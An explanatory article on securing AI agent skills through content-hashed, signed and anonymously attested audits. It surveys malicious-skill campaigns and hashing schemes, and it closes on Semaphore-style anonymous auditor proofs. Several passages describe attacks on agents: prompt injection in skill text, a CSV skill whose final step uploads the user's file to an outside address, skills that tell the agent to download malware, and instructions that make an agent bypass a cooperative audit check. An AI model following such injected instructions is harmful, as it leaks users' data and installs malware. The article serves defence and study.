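# Content-hashed, anonymously attested security audits for AI agent skills and plugins

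## What agent skills are and why people want them audited

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to gain an ability such as summarising spreadsheets or managing a calendar. The agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and call online services for its user. A skill works with the same permissions. A plugin is a larger package that may contain skills. Strangers can publish both on public registries, and in early 2026 security researchers began to find skills there that stole passwords and installed malware.

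One response is the audit record, a signed or proved statement that someone examined a skill, giving the method they used and the verdict they reached. In the most ambitious proposals, the record applies only to the exact files the auditor examined and lapses when any of them changes. A user could check the record without learning who the auditor was or, for a private skill, what the files contain. How much this would protect users depends first on what a skill is.

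### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the open standard for the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. The file opens with a few lines of metadata, including a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters that states what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose, with no restriction on their form. An author may also add scripts in a language such as Python or Bash, reference documents, assets such as templates and data files, and any other files.

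What a skill does can also depend partly on code and instructions outside its folder. Scripts often use packages that other people wrote, and those packages rely on further packages. *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise*, part of a list of skill risks from the software security non-profit OWASP, describes a skill for summarising YouTube videos that imported a package with a misspelt name and so brought in a backdoor. Instructions can also send the agent to a web page, whose owner can change it at any time. *Technical Report* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the security company Snyk, found external dependencies that nobody could verify in advance in 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, a large public registry, and in 21% of the skills the survey had confirmed as malicious.

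Agents load skills in stages to save room in the model's context, which is the text the model uses to work out its next step. At startup, the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent loads that skill's full SKILL.md file, ideally under 5,000 tokens. It opens scripts and reference files only when the task requires them. Every installed skill's description is therefore in the model's context from the start, even if the user never uses that skill.

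The operator's rules, the user's request and a stranger's SKILL.md all reach the model as one run of text. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from the rest. An attacker can steer an agent with a skill's description alone, before any script runs.

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that summarises CSV files, which are plain-text tables. Its steps are ordinary until the last, which is to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. The skill's folder need not contain any malicious code for a scanner to find, because the agent uploads the file itself, using tools it has for legitimate work.

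Real attackers tend to combine prose and code. All the skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed as malicious had malicious code patterns, and 91% also contained prompt injection, meaning text written to hijack a model's behaviour. The prose primes the agent to accept code that a person would refuse. All the confirmed skills also triggered the survey's check for suspicious downloads. This fits The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, which reports that many of the skills it covers contained no malware but instructed the agent to fetch it from elsewhere.

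### How vetting became an issue

The security problems began with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that went viral in early 2026. People connected it to their email, calendars and cryptocurrency wallets. According to OWASP, its registry, ClawHub, ran no automated scan, and an author needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old to publish there.

Some of the first public alarm came from agents. *Moltbook Weekly*, an agent-written blog about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, reports that an agent named Rufio scanned all 286 skills then on the registry and found a credential stealer posing as a weather tool (BornAgainBeardy, 2026). Another agent, eudaemon_0, responded to the finding with a post arguing that "skill.md is an unsigned binary". A SKILL.md file is actually plain text, but eudaemon_0 meant that agents were running strangers' instructions much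 as a computer runs a program, with no signature to show who wrote them or whether anyone had since altered them.

The post called for signed manifests, community audits and reputation. Some commenters wanted a small circle of trusted auditors, others wanted agent identities on a blockchain, and others thought a declared list of permissions should come first. BornAgainBeardy preferred permissions that the agent's software enforces, together with sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the machine. Later research proposals differ in much the same ways.

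*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes how Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, and his OpenClaw agent audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. One of the other six, very probably the skill that Rufio had found, was a weather tool that stole the agent's configuration file. On 2 February, *From Automation to Infection* (2026) by VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines, reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills. OpenClaw then began using VirusTotal to screen what authors published.

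ClawHub meanwhile grew too large to review by hand. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 65,175 listings on 22 June. Of these, 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment, and 85.06% of the skills they could read contained text matching some privileged ability, such as running commands or handling credentials. ClawHub's three automated scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, advises people to use skills "only from trusted sources". That advice leaves open how users can recognise a trusted source, since anyone can call a skill "verified", according to the same list.

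### What the counts of malicious skills measure

Several teams have published totals since February 2026, but they counted in different ways, so the totals cannot be added up or read as a trend. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) labelled skills from a corpus of nearly a hundred thousand. *MalSkills* (2026) covers seven registries and counts only detections confirmed by a manual check. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) relies on a human-reviewed sample of flagged skills, and separates those that concealed their purpose from openly offensive tools for security testers. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) gives the company's total after it filtered out false alarms. The most recent figure, which ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) takes from the security company AIR,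 is a count of public code repositories, not skills, that carry one particular malware kit.

| Date (2026) | Source | Where they looked | Count | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 | Malicious skills, nearly all from one campaign |
| 5 February | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills | 76 | Skills confirmed by hand; many flagged ones left unreviewed |
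| 16 February | Koi | ClawHub, by then over 10,700 skills | 824 | Malicious skills, including the earlier 341 |
| February | *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 skills | 157 | Skills confirmed as malicious |
| March | *MalSkills* | Seven registries | 400 | Skills confirmed by hand out of 620 flagged |
| May | JFrog | ClawHub and Skills.sh | 969 | Malicious skills after removal of false alarms |
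| June | *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 skills on three marketplaces | 82 | Skills with a hidden malicious purpose, in a reviewed sample |
| 26 November | AIR, via ThreatRoundup | Public repositories | 487 | Repositories with one malware kit, 413 of them forks (copies of another repository) |

The rates differ even more than the totals. Koi's first figure is 12% of a small registry during an attack, whereas 157 of 98,380 is 0.16%.

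Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. Snyk's survey reports 76 confirmed malicious skills, 534 skills with at least one critical warning, and 1,467 with a warning of any severity, a group that includes non-malicious skills that handle passwords carelessly. Shen and colleagues cite the 1,467 as malicious payloads, which is about nineteen times the number Snyk confirmed. Labels can also change on review. When Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills for both the author's intent to harm and the skill's ability to cause it, they confirmed 95 as malicious and judged 34 benign. The rest were either risky without bad intent or impossible to decide.

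Copies inflate the totals further. Yang and colleagues found only 193 distinct skills in another collection of 703 malicious ones, and confirmed 148 of the 193. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) pooled 13 public sources and reduced 8,414 malicious records to 7,539 unique skills in 4,588 families of similar structure.

Download counts are a better measure of reach, though Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate them. In August, the security company Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens of malicious skills by running them in a contained environment. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported 1.7 million downloads of one family. The attackers had cloned existing skills and added the malicious code later, so a correct audit of the early copies could have been useless to anyone who installed the later ones.

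### The cryptographic building blocks

A hash function can detect a change of that kind because it turns any file into a short string of fixed length that depends on the file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so when two hashes match, the files are the same. A skill's content hash is computed from its files (how best to hash a whole folder is a separate question). If an auditor examined the CSV skill before someone added the upload step, a user who fetched the altered skill would compute a different content hash from the one in the auditor's record.

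A digital signature shows who vouched for the content, which a hash alone cannot do. The auditor keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, then signs a line such as "content hash 2cf24dba…, verdict: pass". Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that line. If someone changes "pass" to "fail", or one character of the hash, the check fails. OWASP recommends that each skill carry a signature over a hash of SKILL.md and every resource file it declares.

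Suppose that a registry accepts verdicts from four auditors, A, B, C and D. It builds a Merkle tree by hashing each auditor's public key, hashing the results for A and B together and those for C and D together, then hashing these two combined hashes to get the root. To show that C is on the list, C supplies its public key, the hash for D and the combined hash for A and B. Anyone can then recompute the root and check that it matches the registry's. This takes less data than sending the whole list, and the saving grows with the list. For a million entries, twenty hashes are enough.

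A commitment lets an auditor fix a verdict before seeing how others vote, while keeping it secret until later. The auditor hashes the word "fail" together with a long random number and publishes the hash. When the auditor later reveals both, everyone can check that the verdict is the original one. Without the random number, anyone could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which matches the published hash. SIGIL, the registry design that Shen and colleagues propose, optionally lets a developer register only a skill's content hash and keep the files on a local device. This binds the developer to one version but hides the content less completely than a randomised commitment does, because anyone who already has a copy can confirm that it matches.

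Zero-knowledge proofs go further by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind person holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, hides them, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. A friend who sees colours can tell each time whether they were swapped. A bluffer would guess right half the time, so the chance of a bluffer getting twenty correct answers in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the colour-blind person can be confident that the balls differ in colour but still does not know which one is red. Modern systems compress such an exchange into a file that anyone can check. Auditor C could use one to prove that they hold the private key for one of the keys under the root and signed the verdict, without showing which key is theirs. The proof would hide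 C among only four people.

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor, built so that even the machine's owner cannot look inside or interfere. The processor hashes the program it loads there, runs it and signs a report with a key held in the chip. For the CSV skill, the report could record that the program with hash P received the files with hash H and returned "pass". Relying on that report requires trusting the chip and the company that made it. A zero-knowledge proof can establish the same claim mathematically.

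Finally, a transparency log is a public list that an operator can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from without being detected. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates, and OWASP wants skill registries to log every publication, update and deletion. If a registry served one user a doctored copy of the CSV skill, either the copy's hash would be missing from the log and the user's software could refuse to load it, or the hash would be there and the real author could notice it.

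### Three statements that a proof might make

With these parts, a proof about an audit can support any of three statements:

- An accredited auditor signed this verdict.
- This audit program returned this result.
- This skill has this property.

A signature is enough to support the statement about the auditor. If the auditor is to stay anonymous, a zero-knowledge proof of membership can replace the signature. An enclave or a zero-knowledge proof can support the statement about the program. However, users mostly care about the statement about the skill.

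In a case from May 2026, ClawHub's automated audit gave the verdict "Pass" to a skill that posed as an assistant for users of TradingView, a site for following markets. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the skill delivered software that steals data from Macs. Suppose ClawHub had been an accredited auditor, had signed that verdict and had attached a valid proof that its scanner ran on exactly those files. The claim "This skill is not malicious" would still have been false, and checking the signature and the proof would not have revealed that.

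A proof that a program ran establishes a property of a skill when the program can fully determine that property. For example, a program can check that a folder contains no file ending in .py by listing its files. It cannot fully determine whether a skill will lead an agent to leak data, because that depends on the model, the web pages the agent reads and the permissions it holds. Xiong and Zhang point out that the same skill text can carry different powers on different machines. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which compared three scanners over 67,453 skill versions, observes that a skill with harmless content can still be dangerous because it grants the agent too much authority.

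## The case for tying each audit to exact content

An auditor's verdict covers the files the auditor read, but a skill's name or link leads to whatever files its owner keeps there now, which may be different. In the campaign Zenity found, a "pass" tied to a skill's name would still have applied after malicious code was added, while one tied to its content hash would not. On this view, software should ignore an audit record if any file differs even slightly from the audited version.

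SIGIL, by Shen and colleagues, is the fullest design of this kind. A committee of auditors votes on each skill before a registry admits it. The registry stores the skill or its hash, along with the audit report, the skill's declared permissions and a pointer to its previous version. When an agent needs a skill, a loader compares the files with the registry's record before any of their text reaches the model. Shen and colleagues criticise earlier defences because scanners and marketplaces issue verdicts without tying them to the bytes that the agent later loads.

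*Domain-Verified Skills (DVS) Protocol* (Zhou, 2026), an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that expired in September, proposes attaching trust to the address instead, on the principle that "the URL is the Identity". A publisher declares an address prefix, such as Microsoft's section of GitHub, and agents treat every skill under that prefix as verified. This needs no registry or outside certification, and it works with skills that are already online. When the publisher fixes a bug, every agent that fetches the skill gets the fix at once. This is reasonable for a company vouching for its own work, since a user who trusts the company with today's version will probably trust it with tomorrow's. But an outside auditor has no control over what appears at the address next week. The address also gives no protection if someone takes over the publisher's account, which is one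 of the attacks on OWASP's list.

A user can also keep the link but stop its target from changing. The gh skill command, which GitHub (2026) released in April, lets a user fix an installation to one release or one commit (a snapshot of a repository with its own hash). Publishers can make releases immutable, so that even an administrator cannot alter them.

*Ship agent skills like packages*, by the software consultancy Evil Martians, explains the problem with pairing a fixed hash with a link whose content can change. Under a discovery format that Cloudflare drafted, a website lists each of its skills with a link and a hash, and installers must refuse a download that does not match the hash. If the link follows a repository's main branch, the next edit to the skill makes every compliant installer refuse it until the website publishes a new hash. Evil Martians avoids this for its own catalogue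 by serving its own copies of the skills and hashing them in the same step. The refusals are a nuisance for publishers but the correct result for an auditor, because nobody has examined the edited files.

### From a folder to one hash

SHA-256 works on a single string of bytes, but a skill is a folder. If two people zip identical skills and hash the ZIP files, they can get different hashes, as Salát explains in *Fingerprinting AI Agent Skills*, a proposal from the security company Gen. A ZIP file contains timestamps, so zipping the same files a minute apart gives different bytes. Different tools also order and compress the entries differently.

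ClawHub avoids the problem by controlling the packaging. According to OpenClaw, it builds each ZIP file with fixed compression settings and timestamps, then hashes the result. For example, the *VirusTotal security* page for a skill called SecureClaw lists a "benign" verdict, dated 30 April 2026, for "this exact artifact hash". However, the bundle also contains a file with the publisher's details and the version history, so the same skill from two publishers would have two hashes. A user who has only the skill's folder cannot recompute either.

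Salát ignores the packaging and hashes what is inside:

1. Read every file and folder, and discard the archive's own data, such as timestamps and permissions.
2. Write every path in one standard form, and drop the outer folder if everything sits inside one.
3. Set aside skill.sig, the file that holds the signature.
4. Hash each remaining file.
5. Write one line for each file or folder, giving its type, path and hash, and sort the lines by path.
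6. Hash the whole list. The result is the skill's ID.

Standard paths matter because Windows separates folders with a backslash while other systems use a forward slash, and an accented letter such as é can be one character or two, depending on the computer that created the file name. Salát separates the fields in each line with a null byte, which cannot occur in a path. Without a separator, a file named "ab" whose hash begins "cd" and a file named "a" whose hash begins "bcd" could produce the same text.

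Line endings are a harder choice. Windows programs often end each line with two characters where Unix programs use one, and some tools convert between them when they download a file. Salát hashes the raw bytes, so a converted copy gets a new ID, as if it were a different skill. pkg.go.dev's *integrity* (2026), a software package for checking installed skills, converts text files to Unix endings before hashing and leaves other files alone. This prevents false alarms, but it gives two different sets of bytes the same hash and requires a rule for which files count as text. The difference can also matter, since a shell script that works with Unix endings can fail with Windows ones. Raw bytes seem the better choice for an audit record, because a false alarm can usually be resolved by downloading the skill again.

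Computers store some information about a file outside the file itself, such as the executable bit, which lets a user run the file directly as a program. Salát discards this bit, while pkg.go.dev's package keeps it. Discarding it loses little, since an agent can usually run a script that lacks the bit by passing the script to Python or Bash.

Symbolic links are riskier because they point to another path, possibly outside the skill's folder. If the hashing program follows a link, it hashes whatever is at that path on the auditor's machine, and the user's machine may have something else there. The package on pkg.go.dev never follows links inside a skill. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, hashes the text of the path a link points to, so changing the destination changes the hash. An auditor could also reject any skill that contains links.

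Any file that the hashing rule leaves out can change without affecting the hash. Pico, in *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One*, proposes a rule much like Salát's but leaves out hidden files at the top of the folder (those whose names begin with a dot). Salát includes even .DS_Store, a file that macOS creates in folders. Adding one to Salát's two-file example changes the ID from 8cc13e05… to 847c22d5…. The user gets an unnecessary warning, but nobody has to maintain a list of supposedly harmless file names.

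NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* is equally strict. NVIDIA's signature covers everything in the folder except the signature file, and strict verification should fail if anyone adds a file after signing. OWASP recommends a slightly weaker signature, which covers only SKILL.md and declared files and would miss an undeclared file. OWASP's sample code for an integrity check is weaker still because it hashes only SKILL.md.

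A skill also cannot contain its own hash in a file that the hash covers, because adding it would change the hash. Salát and NVIDIA therefore keep the signature in a separate file, which their hashing rules skip. Pico and OWASP also allow the signature in SKILL.md's metadata, in which case the hashing rule has to blank out that entry first.

GitHub's gh skill raises a related problem because it writes the skill's repository, version and git hash into SKILL.md during installation. An auditor who hashes the repository's copy and a user who hashes the installed copy will get different results, even if nobody has tampered with anything. The recorded git hash can't replace hashing the installed files again. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the update command compares the recorded hash with the repository's current one. This detects the publisher's changes but not edits to scripts on the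 user's own disk, which leave the recorded hash unchanged.

### A three-file example

Suppose the skill for summarising CSV files has three files: its instructions, a Python script, and a text file that contains only the word "hello". The root hash is the hash of a sorted list of each file's path and hash. In the table, *a* and *b* stand for the hashes of the instructions and the script, and *r* for the root hash.

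| What the program hashes | Hash before | Hash after "hello" becomes "Hello" |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | *a* | *a* |
| assets/heading.txt | 2cf24dba… | 185f8db3… |
| scripts/summarise.py | *b* | *b* |
| The list of all three paths and hashes | *r* | *r′* |

The new hash for heading.txt changes the second line of the list, which changes the root hash. The auditor's record contains *r*, but the user's computer gets *r′*, so the record does not apply. The other two files keep their hashes, so anyone who has both lists can see which file changed.

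Sorting needs an exact rule too. The usual computer ordering puts capital letters before lowercase ones, so SKILL.md comes first. A program that ignored case would put it last and get a different root hash from the same three files.

Pico ran this kind of test on a real skill with two files, SKILL.md and README.md. The skill's root hash began NDOawr5c (in a notation that uses more letters than the hashes above). Pico then added one byte to README.md, and the new root hash began NoaYktLq. The publisher's signature was still valid, because it covered a statement containing the old root hash and that statement hadn't changed. Only recomputing the hash from the files revealed the change, so software that checks the signature but doesn't recompute the hash would accept a tampered skill.

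### What goes into an audit record

A content hash identifies the files. To act on an audit, a user's software also needs to know what the auditor did, what they concluded and how long the conclusion stands. A usable record for the CSV skill might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why a loader or user needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | *r*, under version 1 of the hashing rule | To recompute the hash in the same way |
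| Method and version | A named scanner, version 1.2, then a human review | To judge what the audit could have caught |
| Verdict and findings | Pass, with one minor warning | To apply a stricter standard than the auditor's |
| Scope | All three files, but no packages or web pages they use | To see what nobody examined |
| Date | 5 December 2026 | To tell which threats were known at the time |
| Expiry | 5 March 2027 | To stop relying on an old judgement |
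| Auditor's signature | Covers every field above | To prevent anyone from moving the verdict to another hash |

It is easy to forget to record the version of the hashing rule. Salát has the publisher sign a short text containing the ID, a version number and the name of the hash function, so that software can still check old signatures if the rules change. An expiry date is also useful, because new knowledge can make an audit outdated even if the bytes stay the same. OpenClaw has all active skills on ClawHub rescanned daily for this reason. An auditor or registry that discovers a mistake before the expiry date needs a way to withdraw the record. OWASP recommends that a registry be able to revoke a signing key, a publisher or a single version of a skill by its digest, and that agents' software check for revocations whenever it loads a skill.

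OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* already has fields for a content hash, a signature, the permissions the skill asks for, and the scanner's version, scan date and result. However, these fields are part of the skill's manifest, and the only signing key in it belongs to the skill's author, so the entry "result: pass" is the author's account of what a scanner found. In an audit record, the auditor has to sign the hash and the verdict together.

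With such a record, the loader's check is short:

1. Compute the content hash from the files, using the rule named in the record.
2. Confirm that it equals the hash in the record and that an auditor the user accepts signed the record.
3. Confirm that the record has not expired and that nobody has revoked it.
4. Confirm that the method and verdict meet the user's own requirements.
5. Load those same files, or refuse if any step fails.

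The loader must make this check before the skill's description reaches the model at startup. The agent may not open a script until days later, and a check at installation cannot detect edits made in between. The loader must therefore either hash the files again at each load or keep the checked copy where no other program can write to it.

### Designs that bind less than the whole skill

MolTrust, a service from Zurich, issues signed credentials for skills that pass an automated scan. According to MolTrust's *350,000 Skills, Zero Cryptographic Trust* (2026), the service fetches a skill's SKILL.md, standardises its text, hashes it and scores it out of 100 on seven checks. MolTrust's *Thousands of agent skills. Zero Cryptographic Trust* adds that a credential costs $5 and lasts 90 days, and that the service records the hash on a public blockchain. Both pages mention only SKILL.md, and according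 to MolTrust's technical summary the service "Audits SKILL.md", so the hash may not cover scripts or other files. If it doesn't, someone could replace every script in a skill and its credential would remain valid.

Even for SKILL.md, the hash may detect fewer changes than MolTrust suggests. The company says a single added space produces a different hash, but it also lists trailing spaces among the invisible variations that its standardisation handles. MolTrust's scoring shows why a record should include findings as well as a verdict. It deducts 30 points for signs that a skill sends data to outsiders, and the pass mark is 70. A skill that fails only this check, which MolTrust itself rates as critical, scores exactly 70 and gets its credential. MolTrust nonetheless tells users that if the hash matches a valid credential, "the skill is safe to load". NVIDIA is more careful about its own signatures: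 "Signing does not prove a skill is safe."

AgentAudit, a public registry of audits made largely by AI agents, records a SHA-256 hash of all of a skill's files, along with the git commit and a second identifier computed from the folder tree. A mismatch is a "hard stop". But AgentAudit's server adds the hash after the audit, from a copy that it downloads itself. If the publisher changed the skill after the agent read it but before the server downloaded it, the registry would attach the verdict to files that the agent never saw. The auditor should compute the hash from the copy it examines and include it in the signed report.

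AgentAudit is itself a skill, so its check is a set of instructions telling the agent to run a script before installing anything. The project calls this "cooperative and instruction-based" and warns that the operating system does not enforce it. An agent that ignores the instructions, perhaps because another skill contains instructions to do so, can install anything without the check. SIGIL instead puts the check in a loader that the model cannot bypass.

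ClawKit's *skill-audit* listing describes a registry on the Solana blockchain that hashes only the skill's main file and stores the first eight hexadecimal characters of the result. The registry appears to shorten the hash to save space, since each row has room for about 100 bytes and a full SHA-256 hash would take at least 32.

Eight hexadecimal characters hold 32 bits, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. That sounds like plenty, but an attacker who writes both versions of a skill needs only two that match each other. Among *n* different files there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a one in 2³² chance of matching. The chance of at least one match is therefore about

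1 − e^(−*n*²/2³³),

which reaches one half when *n* is about 1.177 × 2¹⁶, or 77,000. An attacker also needs one file of the pair to be harmless and the other harmful, which raises the total to about 109,000. At a million hashes a second, an easy rate for an ordinary computer, this takes about a tenth of a second. The attacker could then register the harmless version, collect a good audit and later distribute the other, and the registry's warning about altered content would never appear.

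Matching a skill that somebody else has registered is harder. An even chance of success takes about three billion attempts, or 50 minutes at the same rate. With the full 256-bit hash, even finding two skills that match each other would take about 4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

### How SIGIL links the audit to the agent

SIGIL gives each version of a skill an identifier that depends on more than its files:

skill_id = H(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ timestamp)

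H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the items end to end. If two developers publish identical files, the content hashes match but the identifiers differ, so a copycat cannot take over the original's audit under a new name. Each identifier also fixes a version's place in the skill's history. However, the committee has to audit even an honest copy again, and a user who has only the files cannot work out the identifier.

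For an encrypted skill, the content in the formula includes the encrypted text, so encrypting the same files with a new key would change the identifier even though the auditor's findings would still hold. Salát instead wants an ID that stays the same on every marketplace, so that a warning about a malicious skill on one is useful on the others. The plain content hash is a better label for what an auditor examined, while SIGIL's identifier is better for recording who published it and when. Shen and colleagues in practice use both, since the registry keeps a separate content hash for skills that are encrypted or stored elsewhere. They do not specify how to turn a folder into the single string that the formula needs, so anyone building SIGIL would have to add rules like Salát's.

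The loader's work depends on how the developer has published the skill:

- For a public skill, the registry returns the files themselves. The loader relies on the registry's protection against tampering and does no further cryptographic work at this point.
- For an encrypted skill, the registry returns the encrypted text. The loader decrypts it with a key that only a buyer, or only the developer, can derive. It then hashes the result and compares it with the content hash on record.
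- For a skill kept on the developer's own device, the registry returns only the hash. The loader hashes the local copy at every load and stops if the two differ.

In every case it also compares the permissions that the skill declares with those the user has granted.

The treatment of public skills is the weakest of these. It depends on the loader receiving exactly what the registry holds, but many programs read a blockchain through somebody else's server. Recomputing the hash would remove that dependence and add almost no time. For a skill of typical size, about 13 kilobytes, the loader's checks averaged 0.172 milliseconds for a local skill, including the hashing, and 0.495 milliseconds for the slowest kind of encrypted skill.

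Querying the registry takes far longer. Shen and colleagues ran SIGIL on four kinds of registry, and the average time to fetch and check a skill ranged from 51.7 milliseconds on a tamper-evident database to 157.6 milliseconds on Solana. Even the longer delay is short compared with the seconds a model often takes to answer.

Shen and colleagues tested the protection by altering 50 clean skills in five ways each, and the loader blocked all 250 tampered copies. Since any change to the files changes the hash, this confirms that the software works more than it measures skill at detecting attacks. It does establish the property that supporters of binding want, which is that the agent loads exactly the bytes the auditors approved. The guarantee holds only while attackers cannot replace the loader itself, and the team assumes they cannot.

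The team then submitted the same 250 copies openly, as new versions for the committee to audit. Comparing hashes can't reveal tampering in this case, because a new version is supposed to differ from the old one. The committee rejected 95.1% of the copies, so it approved about a dozen tampered skills. Those would have entered the registry with valid hashes, and the loader would have accepted them.

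## The case for auditors who stay anonymous

Once agents load only the exact files that auditors have approved, attackers have a reason to target the auditors. SIGIL's committee let about a dozen tampered skills through by mistake, and a publisher who knew the members' names could try to get the same result with a threat or a bribe. A registry could keep the names secret, but users would still need to know that a qualified person gave the verdict. Cryptographers have had ways to do both since 1991, and the tools are now fast enough for everyday use, but it is less clear how much skill auditors need them.

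### The pressures on a named auditor

Security researchers often receive threats over what they publish. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat and 31% had received a threat from a criminal. Doe and Whittaker recruited participants through their own sites and social media, so people who had been threatened may be overrepresented.

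After a legal threat, 63% of these people neither withdrew nor changed their work, and 85% of researchers did the same after a threat from a criminal. But up to 37% gave way to a legal threat, sometimes because an employer did not want to risk a lawsuit, and 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work. An auditor who gives way could do more harm than a researcher who withdraws an article, because users would see a "pass" and have no reason to doubt it.

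*Research Threats*, an archive kept by the disclosure project disclose.io, listed 75 confirmed legal threats against researchers by July 2026. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on interviews with dozens of researchers in the United States and Britain, some of whom had abandoned projects or kept vulnerabilities to themselves. Anti-hacking laws probably matter less to someone who reads a skill's files on their own computer than to someone who probes a company's servers. But the researchers named contract law most often, since terms of service can restrict testing and reporting results. They also named defamation. A publisher could bring either claim against an auditor who fails its skill. Some of the researchers publish anonymously as a precaution.

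The best evidence on bribery comes from academic peer review. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, the reviewing platform used by the large AI conference ICLR, exposed the names of authors and reviewers, and someone circulated details of more than ten thousand papers. ICLR found that outsiders had harassed, intimidated and offered bribes to multiple reviewers. It had to restore earlier reviews and scores and give every paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews. According to ICLR's later retrospective, the first reports of threats and collusion came immediately after the leak, which suggests that secrecy had been protecting the reviewers. Neither of ICLR's accounts gives the number of bribes, and getting a conference paper accepted brings different gains from getting a password-stealing skill approved.

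People also argue that anonymity would let employees audit skills when their employers forbid them to publish under their own names. The evidence for this is indirect. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 26% of researchers published without their names, and some respondents used their organisation's name to avoid threats, but neither finding shows that an employer forbade anyone to use their own name.

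None of this evidence is about skill auditors, and much skill auditing has been done openly. Koi, Snyk and Zenity all published their findings under their own names. But these companies have lawyers and a commercial interest in publicity. Researchers who had worked in both universities and industry generally told Pisaniello and colleagues that they felt better protected in industry. The case for anonymity is therefore strongest for individuals, especially when they have to fail a skill from a large company.

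### From group signatures to membership proofs

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. One of their examples was an office printer that only one department may use. The printer has to confirm that a user belongs to the department without identifying them, but if someone prints too much, the director must be able to find out who it was. In a group signature scheme, each member can sign for the group, anyone can check the signature against a single public key, and a manager can open it to identify the signer. In a skill registry, the manager could unmask an auditor who took bribes, but a court order or a bribe could also lead the manager to unmask an auditor.

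In 2001, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced ring signatures, which have no manager who can later identify the signer. The signer collects other people's public keys, without asking them, and produces a signature that any of the key holders could have made. In the paper's example, a cabinet member leaks a story to a journalist, who can confirm that it came from somebody in the cabinet. In the original scheme, the signature grows with the number of keys, and a reader cannot tell whether two signatures came from two people or from one person signing twice. A registry that counts votes needs to detect repeat signers, and later variants of the scheme make this possible.

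Anonymous credentials let people prove a fact about themselves without showing who they are. Rosenberg (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, traces them to Chaum's work in the early 1980s and notes that few have reached wide use. One reason is that cryptographers built each scheme for a particular kind of statement, so proving a new kind often required an expert to redesign the scheme. With modern general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs, a programmer can write the statement as a small program and leave the cryptography to existing tools.

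Semaphore, an open-source protocol for anonymous votes and endorsements, works this way. It builds on the Merkle tree described earlier, where auditor C showed a public key and two hashes to prove that the key was on the registry's list. With Semaphore, C does the same calculation inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the reader can see the root and check that the calculation worked without seeing the key or the hashes.

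### One anonymous audit, step by step

Suppose a registry has accredited twelve auditors and one of them examines the CSV skill, whose content hash is *r*. H is again a hash function, and ‖ means joining items end to end.

1. Each auditor picks a long random secret *s*, derives a public key from it and hashes the key. The result is the auditor's commitment. The registry checks the auditor's qualifications and adds the commitment to its list.
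2. The registry arranges the twelve commitments in a Merkle tree and publishes the root *R*.
3. The auditor examines the skill and hashes the audit record: *m* = H(*r* ‖ verdict ‖ method ‖ expiry).
4. The auditor computes a nullifier, *n* = H(*r* ‖ *s*).
5. The auditor's computer produces a proof that it knows a secret whose commitment lies under *R* and which gives *n* when hashed with *r*. The proof also incorporates *m*, so it fails if anyone changes the record.
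6. The auditor publishes the record, the proof, *R* and *n*, but keeps *s* and the commitment's place in the tree private.

Semaphore's *Circuits* calls *m* the "message" and *r* the "scope", a topic on which each member can act only once. Semaphore's developers had votes and endorsements in mind, so using a skill's content hash as the scope is an adaptation.

A user's loader then makes six checks:

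| Check | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The loader's own hash of the files equals *r* | The record is about these files |
| The registry has published *R* | The group is the accredited one |
| The fields of the record hash to *m* | The verdict, method and expiry match the proof |
| The proof is valid for *R*, *r*, *m* and *n* | Some member of the group made this record |
| No other record for *r* carries *n* | That member has voted only once on these files |
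| The expiry date has not passed | The verdict is still in force |

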